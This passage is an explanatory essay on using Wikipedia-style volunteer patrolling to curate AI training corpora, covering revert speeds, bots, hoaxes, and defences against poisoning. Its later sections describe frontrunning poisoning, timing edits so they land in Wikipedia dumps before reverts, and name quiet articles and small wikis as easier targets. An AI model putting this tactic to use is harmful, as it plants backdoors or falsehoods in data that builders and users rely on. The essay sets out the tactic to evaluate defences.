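# Volunteer moderation as a model for curating open AI training data

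## What would it mean to moderate a training corpus the way Wikipedia is moderated?

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, and volunteers do nearly all the work of keeping it in order. Researchers call this *peer production*, in which many unpaid people make a shared resource, mostly choosing their own tasks. Some write articles. Others *patrol*, checking recent changes and undoing the bad ones, with help from bots, which are programs that edit automatically.

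Like Wikipedia, open training data is a shared resource. A language model first learns from a *pretraining corpus*, a very large body of text, and several research groups publish theirs for anyone to download and reuse. Most of the text comes from the web, where some pages are illegal, some are abusive, and some may have been put there specifically for models to learn from. A few researchers have suggested that communities could look after these datasets the way Wikipedians look after the encyclopedia.

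### One bad edit

If somebody without an account deletes half of a Wikipedia article, the change goes live immediately, and any other user can then *revert* it by restoring an earlier version of the page. *HelloFresh* (2024), a paper that tests language models on real editorial decisions, reports that people made around seven million edits to Wikipedia in January 2024 and that users reverted 300,000 of them, or about one in 23. Many of the reverted edits were probably clumsy rather than malicious.

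Wikipedia checks some edits before publishing them. Filters block some edits that match known patterns of abuse. English Wikipedia also has a setting called Pending Changes, which it reserves for pages that attract a lot of vandalism. An administrator (a volunteer the community has chosen to block users and delete or protect pages) can switch it on for a page. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), the setting hides edits by new and unregistered users until somebody has reviewed them.

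A reader of the damaged article may not notice the missing paragraphs, but a patroller sees the deletion at once because Wikipedia keeps every version of a page and can show any two side by side with the changes highlighted. Editors call this display a *diff*. In *Working Within Wikipedia*, Geiger (2009) described the programs that present these diffs to patrollers. One of them, Huggle, queues new edits with the most suspicious first. It treats edits as suspicious if they are full of obscenities or gibberish, remove a lot of text, or come from people whom others have already reverted or warned. With one click, the patroller reverts the edit and brings up the next, and the program can leave the author a prewritten warning at the same time.

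That warning also serves as a record on the author's talk page, a public page for messages to that user, and carries a code for its level, from one to four. When another patroller catches the same person, perhaps on a different article and without knowing about the earlier patroller, the software supplies the last level and the patroller issues the next one. If the vandalism continues after the fourth warning, a patroller can report the author to the administrators with the diffs as evidence, and an administrator decides whether to block. Geiger put the number of blocks at 500 to 1,000 a day. Passing a case to heavier measures or to people with more authority is called *escalation*, and here it happens without anybody planning it. The Signpost (2008), Wikipedia's own newspaper, summarized the routine as "revert, warn, check, report."

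Geiger and Ribes (2010), in *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia*, followed one such vandal. According to Lisle's (2020) summary of the same title, the vandal made 20 false edits in an hour, and four people dealt with them. Vaseva, in *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"*, copied out the paper's account of how the case ended. A patroller who had already reported the vandal could only add the newest offence to that report. Huggle then showed the open report to an administrator, with the option of a temporary block, and a bot removed the obsolete report. Geiger and Ribes concluded that this kind of patrolling often takes "little to no specific knowledge about a given article." Patrollers rely on common sense and skill with the tools, which is enough because a bad edit is usually obvious in a diff.

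Some damage slips past the queue. The research plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* groups the responses to damage by speed: filters that act before publication, bots that often revert within seconds, people who catch an edit within seconds or minutes, and editors who come across the damage days or, in rare cases, years later.

### How an open corpus comes about

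Builders usually start a pretraining corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a foundation collects in successive crawls, and nobody submits pages to the corpus. Each crawl gives the builders a *snapshot*, a fixed copy of a changing source.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a team built FineWeb, a large English corpus. The team took 96 web snapshots and extracted the readable text from each stored page. It then applied basic filters, which *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the multilingual sequel, describes in detail. A blocklist of web addresses removed adult sites, and a language classifier kept only pages that it scored at 0.65 or higher for English, about 40% of the total. Next, the team removed near-copies within each snapshot using MinHash, which reduces each document to a short fingerprint so that a computer can find similar texts without comparing them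 in full. Two more rounds of rules removed further pages. Before release, the team masked email addresses and public IP addresses. The final corpus has 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) shows that other corpora follow much the same plan, with their own rules. These pipelines discard much of their material. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with published training data, started with 104 crawls from 2013 to 2024. Its address blocklists removed about 1% of the pool. The rule-based steps together removed 76%, and an English filter removed another 2.5%, leaving about a fifth of the material for the later stages.

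Builders already throw out most of what they collect, so the standard they use matters more than the amount they remove. The FineWeb team justified each step by training test models and showing that the step improved their scores. That is a sensible way to find good text for training a model, but it gives no particular reason to expect the remaining pages to be lawful or honest. People write the rules, but no one routinely decides whether to keep a particular page.

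Wikipedia is itself used as training data. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) explained in *Wikimedia data for AI* that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, publishes regular dumps of its content, and that researchers remove redirects and other non-content pages and strip out the markup to get plain text. This text leaves out the diffs, warnings and talk page arguments, so a model builder gets the outcome of moderation on the day of the dump but not the means to continue it.

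Builders use a *fine-tuning dataset* to shape the behaviour of a model that has already finished pretraining. Its entries are tasks with an explicit input and output, such as a question and its answer. People write some of these examples, models generate others, and builders often merge several existing collections. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than pretraining corpora. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures of 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 45 billion for all the data that shaped the Olmo 3 family afterwards, a ratio of about 130 to one. Volunteer moderation can also supply fine-tuning data. Johnson and colleagues list a project that fine-tuned models in 47 languages to predict whether an edit will be reverted.

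### Illegal, poisoned and harmful content

Most of what could be wrong with a corpus is not vandalism. Some material, most clearly child sexual abuse material (CSAM), is illegal to hold or share, whatever the intent. In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) pointed to LAION, a dataset of public web content used in much image-model training, which turned out to include links to illegal content.

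Other material is planted to change how the resulting model behaves, which is called *data poisoning*. The change may be a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears. A poisoned document can be lawful, polite and well written. Unlike most vandals, who want people to see the result, poisoners do best if nobody notices it.

*Harmful* material, such as racist abuse, pornography or bad medical advice, is lawful and nobody planted it to affect a model, but some people don't want a model to learn from it. People disagree fundamentally about what counts as harmful. In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) gave the mild example of a dataset on tax law and monetary policy, which suits a model for retirement planning but makes little sense for one that writes children's stories. They added that language people accept today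 may offend them later.

A document can belong to more than one of these categories, but they are worth separating because a reviewer needs a different reason to remove each. A reviewer removes illegal content because it breaks a law. The reason to remove poisoned content is someone's intention or the content's effect on a model, and the reviewer may not be able to tell either from the text. Removing harmful content depends on a judgement that other reasonable people may reject.

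### Who has proposed it

Tarkowski and Warso, writing for Open Future, a European think tank, offer the fullest plan. They would run a training dataset as a commons, a resource that a community governs under its own rules. Their six principles are openness with necessary restrictions, documentation, respect for the choices of the people whose data or works are included, protection of the commons against one-sided extraction, quality, and a trusted institution that works with a community. Wikipedia is one of their models for the last principle. The Wikimedia Foundation is the institution, volunteers create and maintain the content, and written norms govern relations between the two. Tarkowski and Warso expect a commons to widen access to good data and keep it under democratic control, though they grant that it is no "silver bullet." Their quality principle covers bias, discriminatory or illegal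 elements, and AI-generated text, but not deliberate poisoning.

Feldman and colleagues argue that AI companies extract value from the web and give little back. They propose instead training a model on content that people contribute willingly, with Wikipedia as "a potential blueprint," and would adapt its clear guidelines, version control and dispute resolution. They hope this would bring more diverse data and more trust. They are also the most candid about the difficulties. They ask who the gatekeepers would be and whether volunteers could curate such datasets at all, and they think volunteers would almost certainly need automated tools, which bring biases of their own. They also doubt that willing contributions could match the scale of commercial data.

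That blueprint may work for donated text but not for the crawled text that fills most corpora today. Willing contributors resemble Wikipedia editors in that they have accounts, and moderators can warn or block them. Someone whose web page was crawled has probably never heard of the corpus, so Wikipedia's system of escalating warnings can't be applied to them.

The third proposal, Yin's *Redefining Value*, is a short position paper for CSCW, a research conference on cooperative work with computers. It would combine Wikipedia's governance norms with *influence scores*, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's performance. Calculating them requires a trained model, a snapshot of the dataset and a benchmark, and the scores can be totalled by page or by contributor. Yin expects the scores to identify the contributions that shape a model most, and the norms to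 inform how people review, recognise and include them. Yin concedes that the scores "highlight what matters but not why."

Model builders already have technical methods for choosing training data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a language model meant to run on phones and similar devices, selects data by its estimated effect on the abilities its developers want. These estimates show some promise for directing volunteers' attention, since nobody can look at everything. But they measure influence on the chosen benchmark, and a competent attacker would design a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary benchmarks, so the scores could easily lead reviewers to check the wrong data.

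None of these proposals reports a trial. Volunteers have built datasets, such as Mozilla's Common Voice speech recordings, but contributing data is a different job from moderating it. The proposals would mostly borrow Wikipedia's norms, institutions and ways of settling disputes. They give much less attention to patrolling, which is how material actually gets removed.

### What patrolling depends on

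Patrolling works on Wikipedia because the site has certain features, and the comparison turns on whether datasets have them too.

Changes to Wikipedia are small and visible, so a patroller can compare a few altered lines with the lines they replaced. A crawled corpus arrives in bulk. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes FineWeb2 as containing about five billion documents. FineWeb2's builders could list the differences between releases, but the list would consist of whole documents, with no earlier versions to compare them with. A fine-tuning dataset that grows by small contributions is much more like a wiki.

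A Wikipedia article also nearly always has a good earlier version, so a patroller only needs to see that it was better an hour ago, without knowing what it ought to say. Nobody has vouched for an earlier version of a crawled page, so a reviewer has to judge the page on its own. However, wrongly deleting a Wikipedia article does real damage, while wrongly dropping one page from a corpus of trillions of tokens has almost no effect on its users. Reviewers of a corpus could therefore remove pages far more readily, at least until their mistakes pile up on one dialect or subject.

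Any of Wikipedia's many readers can fix errors that patrollers miss. People use training corpora too, but only the training program goes through the text from end to end, and it does so without reporting errors.

Finally, Wikipedia edits are easy to undo. One revert repairs the page for everyone who visits it afterwards. FineWeb2 has something faintly similar, a form through which people can ask for their personal data to be removed. But datasets are reused in other datasets. The MobileLLM-R2 team combined three corpora derived from Common Crawl with other sources, and removing duplicates cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because the Common Crawl corpora overlapped. A page that volunteers delete from one corpus may therefore survive in others and in every copy already downloaded. Deleting it also doesn't change models that have already trained on it.

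## How fast do volunteers remove vandalism, and what do they miss?

Volunteers and bots undo most of the vandalism they find within minutes or hours. Researchers usually measure this speed by the *time to revert*, the time between a bad edit and its removal, so their studies leave out vandalism that nobody has noticed. Dataset builders copying these methods would most want to know about that missed vandalism, but only a few studies have tried to measure it.

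### Filters

Wikimedia Phabricator lists three systems that check edits before publication: AbuseFilter, which looks for patterns of editing, and separate blacklists for spam and page titles. English Wikipedia has had edit filters since 2009. A filter can refuse an edit. According to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on the subject, it can also warn the author, who can still save the edit, or tag the edit for patrollers to check. Volunteers test a new filter by having it only log edits. The notes recommend using the heaviest measures rarely, and only after a thorough discussion of what counts as an undesirable edit.

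Filters are crude and work best on vandalism that recurs in the same form. Revert statistics don't capture their effect, because nobody needs to revert an edit that never went live, but the effect may be large. In 2023 a volunteer from Croatian Wikipedia, commenting on the Wikimedia Foundation's *How many edits would Automoderator revert per day at different caution levels?*, wrote that the wiki blocked about 200 IP addresses a month, that filters had done most of the blocking since May 2022, and that vandalism had dropped hugely. This is one editor's impression, but if it's right, a wiki may have few reverts because its filters are good.

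### Bots

Once an edit is live, a bot may score it and revert it within seconds. Volunteers have built such bots for nine language editions of Wikipedia, according to a Wikimedia Foundation survey. The English edition uses ClueBot NG, and an accident gave researchers a good way to measure its contribution.

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the outages as natural experiments because little else about the site or its volunteers changed. The overall time to revert almost doubled. Editors also reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages at first, though they got to those edits later. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that other parts of the system had taken over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

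ClueBot NG seems mainly to speed up the removal of vandalism that people would have found anyway. A faster bot of the same kind would remove obvious damage sooner but do little about subtle damage. The bot's outages lasted weeks at most, so they don't show whether volunteers would have kept up for a year. Delays matter even when someone eventually fixes everything, because until then readers see the damage and anyone who takes a snapshot of the site copies it.

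The Wikimedia Foundation now offers Automoderator, a tool that any community can switch on. It uses a *revert-risk model*, a program that scores each edit from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be reverted. Automoderator reverts edits that score above a threshold chosen by the community. In an interview on archive.tw, Chris Albon of the Foundation put the threshold on Turkish Wikipedia at about 0.985. Albon said the tool is meant to spare volunteers grunt work, such as deleting a string of swear words from an article.

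A threshold that high leaves most of the work to people. The Wikimedia Foundation used 2022 data to estimate how many edits Automoderator would revert each day if it ignored administrators, bots, new pages and people undoing their own edits. On English Wikipedia it would revert 46 a day at a threshold of 0.99 and 308 at 0.97. The numbers were 2 and 13 on German Wikipedia, 15 and 31 on Japanese, and 1 and 8 on Indonesian. The Croatian volunteer estimated that this was about 1% of all reverted edits and didn't think it looked like much help.

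With a lower threshold, Automoderator catches more bad edits but also makes more mistakes. In 2026, Wikimedia Foundation staff began comparing it with the volunteers' bots in *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, starting with Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in plain language for learners. They used a threshold of 0.87, which Indonesian data had suggested would produce about 1% errors. Of 4,508 edits made in the last week of January, Automoderator would have reverted about 83 a day, or 13% of the total. Everyone on the wiki combined reverted 509, or 11%. For Automoderator's reverts to be correct, it would have had to catch every bad edit that people caught and many that they missed. A staff member thought this unlikely and concluded that the Indonesian threshold probably didn't suit Simple English.

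The wiki's existing bot reverted only 0.7% of the edits, whereas Automoderator would have reverted 87.5% of them. Other users later undid 6.2% of the bot's reverts, but the bot made only about 32 reverts that week, so that percentage represents two edits. The equivalent rate on Romanian Wikipedia was 1.7%.

The comparison also found that Bulgarian Wikipedia's bot hadn't run since August 2025 and that Portuguese Wikipedia's appeared to have made no edits since 2020. Spanish Wikipedia has replaced its bot with Automoderator. A volunteer-run bot works only as long as someone maintains it, and the ClueBot NG outages suggest that when one stops, vandalism stays up longer but nothing obviously breaks.

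### Cobb's hundred articles

People handle the vandalism that the filters and bots miss. Some watch the list of recent changes, often with a program such as Huggle. Others keep a *watchlist*, a personal list of pages whose changes they want to see. Readers and passing editors come across the rest by chance. Researchers can rarely tell which of these led to a given revert, because the page history records when somebody undid an edit but not how they found it.

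The clearest small study of the whole process is *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009), by Loren Cobb, a mathematical sociologist and Wikipedia editor. On 11 June 2009, Cobb took 100 random articles from English Wikipedia, searched back through each page's history for the most recent clear case of vandalism, then read forwards to see when somebody had corrected it. Seventy-five of the articles had no vandalism in their history. In 23 of the other 25, somebody had eventually corrected the most recent case.

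Cobb published the raw times for those 23. Rounded down to whole minutes, five cases lasted 0 minutes, four lasted 1 and two lasted 2. The remaining twelve lasted 4, 5, 8, 9, 19, 73, 213, 490, 672, 2,442, 14,176 and 152,996 minutes. The median, which people usually quote, is four minutes. The mean is about 7,440 minutes, or a little over five days.

One edit, which survived for 106 days, accounts for nearly all of that gap and 89% of the total survival time. Without it, the mean for the other 22 falls to less than 14 hours, while the median barely changes. Cobb argued that such outliers should be expected because vandalism survival follows a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extremely long cases are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Cobb fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the share of edits that survive longer than a time *t* is proportional to *t* raised to the power −α, and estimated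 α at between 0.25 and 0.40.

With α at 0.3, the share of edits still standing halves each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. If 40% of edits last longer than 10 minutes, then 20% last longer than 100 minutes and 10% longer than 1,000. Each step has half as many edits as the one before, but they last ten times as long, so it adds about five times as much to the total time. The total therefore grows without limit, and the mean of the distribution is infinite. In reality no edit could have lasted longer than Wikipedia itself, which was eight years old at the time. But the average of a sample still depends on its one or two longest-lasting edits, and another sample of the same size could give a very different average.

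The median also has a weakness, since it doesn't show how long the slower half of the corrections took. It leaves out the two edits that nobody had corrected. With those added to the end of the list, the median of all 25 is still only five minutes, but five of the 25 lasted longer than a day, and one of the two uncorrected edits had been there since February 2007. So the same 25 articles support both the claim that Wikipedia fixes vandalism in minutes and the claim that a fair amount of it stays for a long time.

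Cobb also thought the long, smooth decline in the curve came from ordinary readers and editors coming across vandalism. There were more corrections in the first two minutes than that curve predicted, and Cobb attributed the extra ones to volunteers patrolling recent changes.

Twenty-five cases are too few to estimate the distribution of the slowest removals. Each article counted once, so a page vandalised every week had no more weight than one vandalised once. Cobb also recorded only clear vandalism, so an article with a false date that nobody could recognise as false would have been counted as never vandalised. The list therefore understates how many removals were slow.

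### Newer measurements

Much larger studies have since measured speed automatically. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) covers all edits from January 2021 to June 2022. It identifies reverts by the phrases editors typically leave in their comments and assumes that each one undid the edit just before it. On English Wikipedia, about 35% of reverts came more than 30 minutes after that edit. Some of these times are too short, because other edits may have come between the damage and the repair. In Cobb's sample, seven of the 23 corrected cases, or 30%, had lasted more than half an hour. The two methods are very different and Cobb's sample was tiny, but these figures don't suggest that reverting has become much faster.

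*Spike*, a 2026 engineering study by the Wikimedia Foundation, looked at the full history of every wiki the Foundation runs. Its first pass found 467 million reverted edits, of which only 55% were reverted within 48 hours and 13% after more than a year. If all those reverts had been repairs of vandalism, Wikipedia would have been in much worse shape than Cobb's median suggests.

Many of the reverts that seemed to come late were false. The software used to detect reverts counted one whenever a page went back to exactly the same text as an earlier version, and things like page moves can produce the same pattern. A check of a sample of late reverts on English Wikipedia found that half were false. Wiktionary, a sister project that makes a dictionary, had added a great many more when its editors removed a type of link they no longer needed. A recount that included only edits the wiki software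 itself had tagged as reverted since 2020 found that 70% of reverts came within 48 hours across all projects, and 78% on Wikipedias.

About a fifth of Wikipedia's reverts still come more than two days after the edit, but not all of these are bad edits caught late. The colleague pointed out that when editors revert something long after it was written, the edit was usually fine at the time and the norms or context have since changed. The tag also has gaps because it reaches back only 15 edits. A revert is therefore decent evidence of a bad edit if it comes quickly, but only weak evidence if it comes after a year. Anyone hoping to use Wikipedia's reverts as labels for training a filter would need to separate the quick reverts from the late ones.

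### Differences between languages

Before the correction, the share of reverts made after 48 hours ranged from 10% to 50% across wikis. Some of that variation must come from the same false positives, so the figures don't reliably rank how well each community patrols. Other evidence shows that communities differ a lot in the help they get from software.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* describes a 2025 test of the revert-risk model on many Wikipedias. For each wiki, engineers set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted, then counted how many of the reverted edits it flagged.

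| Wikipedia | Reverted edits | Share the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 4,914 | 97% |
| Vietnamese | 20,735 | 85% |
| German | 135,169 | 80% |
| Hindi | 7,966 | 57% |
| Japanese | 55,274 | 56% |
| Cantonese | 1,742 | 40% |
| Malay | 8,896 | 30% |

Flagging edits at random would reach 15%, so the model did only twice as well as chance on Malay Wikipedia. The engineers intended this setting to produce a list of suspicious edits for people to review, not to revert edits automatically. On German Wikipedia, fewer than one in five of the flagged edits had been reverted.

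The test treats the volunteers' decisions as correct, so it penalizes the model for flagging a bad edit that every volunteer missed. This will happen more often on wikis with fewer patrollers, which makes the test least reliable on the wikis that most need help. The same problem would affect any tool trained on volunteers' decisions about a dataset.

Many small Wikipedias have hardly any active patrollers or administrators. The Wikimedia Foundation notes that global volunteers, who monitor dozens or even hundreds of wikis, do a substantial part of the work against vandalism there. They can recognise a blanked page in any language, but they would probably miss a false claim about local politics in a language they don't read.

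Larger wikis have gaps as well. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[WE1.5.3] Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* found that nobody had reviewed 68% of the Swedish Wikipedia edits it examined from October 2024, although most of these had low risk scores. The noticeable share of unreviewed edits with high risk scores on German and Polish Wikipedia is more worrying.

### Hoaxes

Every number so far depends on somebody noticing a change. Hoaxes are harder to notice because their creators want them to look like ordinary articles. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. They left out false statements inside genuine articles because Wikipedia has no way of marking a single fact as a hoax, so they could not search for them.

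Experienced editors patrol new articles on English Wikipedia, either approving them or flagging them as suspicious. They check 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long hoaxes went unflagged after this check. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month, but 1% lasted more than a year.

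A hoax that survived its first day had a 90% chance of lasting another day, a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving, as with heavy tails like Cobb's. After patrollers had passed an article, nobody had a particular reason to look at it again.

A hoax Wikipedia article about the "Bicholim conflict", which never happened, held "good article" status for half a decade before editors exposed it in 2012. At least one nonfiction book presented "Jar'Edo Wens", an Aboriginal Australian god invented in another hoax, as real. The figure of one in a hundred for long-lived hoaxes covers only hoaxes that somebody found, so the true share is higher if others remain undetected.

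### What stays up

Volunteers quickly remove vandalism that is obvious and on a page people are watching. Plausible vandalism lasts longer, particularly on pages that few people read. The evidence is stronger for the effect of plausibility than for the effect of low readership.

Cobb judged that about 84% of the vandalism in the sample came from adolescents fooling around. About half of the rest, only two cases, seemed to come from people who wanted to leave a permanent and nearly invisible mark, for example by misspelling an obscure name or changing a location to another believable one. Patrollers working through a queue don't usually know enough about the subject to see that such an edit is wrong.

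In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how often editors quickly corrected small, inaccurate changes. Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), after the site and its community had changed a good deal, and got "surprisingly similar results." Magnus calls the original methods crude, so the comparison is weak evidence. But even a crude test should have shown some improvement if better bots had solved the problem of small falsehoods.

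Hoaxes with more daily readers tended to be caught sooner, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between survival time and daily views. Hoaxes that survived at least a week had a median of three views a day, only slightly fewer than the 3.5 for ordinary articles created on the same days. Twenty-four hoaxes got more than 10,000 views before anyone exposed them. Thousands of readers can miss a false article that looks right, and a corpus whose pages nobody reads can't rely on even that much scrutiny.

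Whether an article looks legitimate depends a lot on its formatting. Kumar and colleagues compared legitimate articles with 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. The successful hoaxes were nearly twice as long as the legitimate articles, with a median of 134 words against 71, and had about as many links to other Wikipedia articles. Hoaxes that patrollers caught immediately had few or no links. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of 311 hoax articles, similarly explains that hoaxes are hard to detect because they often follow Wikipedia's official style guidelines. Articles that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes tended to be badly formatted. Patrollers who judge by appearance will therefore miss well-formatted hoaxes and wrongly flag articles by honest beginners, and AI can now write long, well-formatted articles for anyone.

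Kumar and colleagues then tested how well people could spot hoaxes from the text alone. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with genuine articles of similar length and formatting, and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web. Ten people judged each of the 320 pairs. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect articles that were shorter or had fewer links, although the hoaxes were usually longer than the genuine articles.

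A computer program reached 86% accuracy on the same pairs. It used information that the human raters lacked, including how long the author had been on Wikipedia, how many edits they had made and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before. When Kumar and colleagues restricted the program to the appearance of the article, its accuracy dropped to 47%, which is no better than guessing. Real patrollers can look at the information the program used and can also search the web, so they should do better than the raters. Someone reviewing a crawled web page for a training corpus may have little more than the text and its address.

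Finally, they ran the program over Wikipedia's entire history to look for hoaxes that nobody had caught. One article it flagged was a biography of "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article, which had been on Wikipedia for six years and eleven months.

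## Would a waiting period before each release keep bad edits out of a dataset?

Waiting a day and then applying patrollers' corrections would keep out most bad edits made just before a builder copies the site, since about nine in ten reverts on English Wikipedia come within a day of the edit. Older damage would mostly remain, as would anything that no patroller objects to.

Waiting matters because a revert fixes only the live page. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the site, so dataset builders work from its regular dumps. Suppose somebody adds a false sentence to an article at noon, the dump software copies the article at 12:03, and a patroller reverts the edit at 12:04. The revert doesn't change the copy, so everyone who downloads that dump gets the false sentence, even years later.

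### How many articles are exposed

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues estimated how often a deliberately timed edit would end up in a Wikipedia dump. They called the tactic *frontrunning poisoning* because the attacker gets the edit into the dump before moderators revert it. They thought it would be unethical to make bad edits to measure how quickly moderators responded, so they used only Wikipedia's public edit history. In 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia, about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit.

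The team combined these revert times with an estimate of how accurately an attacker could time an edit, and concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They acknowledged that rate limits and blocks would stop an attacker long before they edited that many. The figure makes more sense as the chance, about one in 15, that a single well-timed edit to a typical article gets into the dump. It is probably too low for an article that an attacker particularly cares about, since it allows for only one attempt.

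The same calculation for 35 other languages gave results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of those Wikipedias were more exposed than the English one. The team attributed this mainly to easier timing on smaller wikis rather than to slower patrollers. None of the team was an active Wikipedia editor, so their lists of revert phrases were imperfect and the figure for any one language is rough. Exposure matters more outside English because other languages have less text on the web and their datasets rely more on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, an early Google language model, learned entirely from Wikipedia in 104 languages.

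### Copying articles in random order

As one defence, the team proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker then can't tell when an article will be copied and has to keep a bad edit up throughout to be sure it is copied. The team put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours is up for 2.5/24 of that time, so random order would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%, of articles.

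That calculation uses a single average for removal times that vary enormously, so it is safer to work edit by edit. Suppose an attacker makes an edit just as the copying starts, the copying takes *T* minutes, and somebody reverts the edit after *t* minutes. The probability that the article is copied before the revert is *t*/*T* if *t* is shorter than *T*, and 1 otherwise. The share of bad edits that reach the dump is the average of this probability over all of them.

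Cobb's 25 cases of vandalism from 2009 show how much difference this makes. With *T* at 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours, about 24% of the bad edits would reach the dump, so random order would protect 76%. The 20 cases that somebody fixed within a day contribute only about 4 percentage points of that 24%. The other five, including the two that nobody had fixed, are certain to get in and contribute 20. The simple formula doesn't work for these cases, because it gives 99.7% protection with their median of four minutes and none with their mean of more than five days.

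Cobb's sample is small and old, and it only illustrates the effect. Adding or removing two slow cases would change the result by about eight points. The Carlini team's figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. By their count, about 10% of reverts take longer than a day, and all of those edits would get into the dataset. Another 22% take between an hour and a day. If those times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they add nearly 7 points, for a total of about 17% and a protection rate of about 83%.

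Stretching out the copying helps less than the formula predicts. For a week-long snapshot, the formula gives 98.5% protection, while Cobb's cases give 82%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker won't use *Sybil accounts*, multiple accounts run by one person posing as different people, to restore the edit after each revert. Random order removes only the attacker's advantage in timing and does nothing about ordinary vandalism already on the page.

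### Holding the copy back

The team's other defence is a *hold period*, a delay between copying the data and releasing it. The Wikimedia Foundation would copy each article and hold the copy while patrollers kept reverting bad edits on the live site. Before the release, the software would update the copy with only the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime.

The copy has to be frozen at the start of the hold, because software that waited a day and then copied the live page would pick up whatever somebody had added in the last few minutes. Corrections to the frozen copy have to be limited to trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could use the hold to delete good text or restore bad text. This restriction also gives the hold an advantage over random order, since putting an edit back on the live page doesn't affect the frozen copy. The scheme does assume that the trusted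 editors deserve that trust.

The team estimated that lengthening the hold from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would get through. Cobb found similar results in a much smaller sample.

| Hold period | Reverts made in time (Carlini's team) | Cases fixed in time (Cobb) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| 1 hour | 68% | 16 of 25 (64%) |
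| 1 day | 90% | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| 1 week | not given | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| 30 days | not given | 22 of 25 (88%) |

Most of the gap at one day comes from the two edits that nobody had fixed, which a count of reverts leaves out. Without them, Cobb's figure is 20 of 23, or 87%.

The gains come slowly after the first day. Extending the hold from five minutes to a day, 288 times as long, cuts the share of bad edits that get through to a fifth. That is close to Cobb's heavy-tailed pattern, in which the share halves with every tenfold increase in time. If the pattern continues, a ten-day hold would let through about 5% of bad edits and a hundred-day hold about 2.5%.

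A hold of ten days, or even a month, looks worthwhile for a corpus that people will use for years, since the text would be only slightly out of date. It requires no patrolling beyond what volunteers already do. But the later a revert comes, the less reliable it is as a correction.

These percentages apply to edits made around the time of the copying. A snapshot also contains all the earlier vandalism that nobody has fixed, and most of that is likely to be old, because an edit that stays up for 100 days is 100 times as likely to be there at a random moment as one that stays up for a day. Two of Cobb's hundred articles still contained vandalism on the day of the study.

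If Cobb's 23 corrected cases were typical, a one-day hold would remove only about 3% of the vandalism in a snapshot from a random moment. The figure is that low because one edit lasted 106 days, and without it the share is about 24%. Either way, a hold works much better against somebody who times an attack to the snapshot than against Wikipedia vandalism in general.

Attackers may not behave like ordinary vandals. Carlini's team pointed out that they could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or make gradual changes that look valid to a human reader. A one-day hold would catch fewer than 90% of such edits, and revert statistics can't show how many fewer.

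### Edits that follow the rules

Some edits could influence a model without breaking any of Wikipedia's rules. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 articles. One of the three researchers belongs to this loose group of volunteers, who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains.

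The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated passages from Wikipedia. They then estimated which passages had most influenced the model's predictions on questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages all came from the group's edits. For general questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, about as many as expected by chance.

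Unsurprisingly, text about animal welfare helped most with questions about animal welfare, especially since it made up half of the training data. The researchers also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell a user. So the experiment doesn't show that 125 edits would noticeably change a model trained on trillions of words. But the edits are a good example of what a waiting period lets through. They are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, so patrollers have no reason to revert them, and a dataset builder who wanted to leave them out would need another reason.

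### The rest of the web

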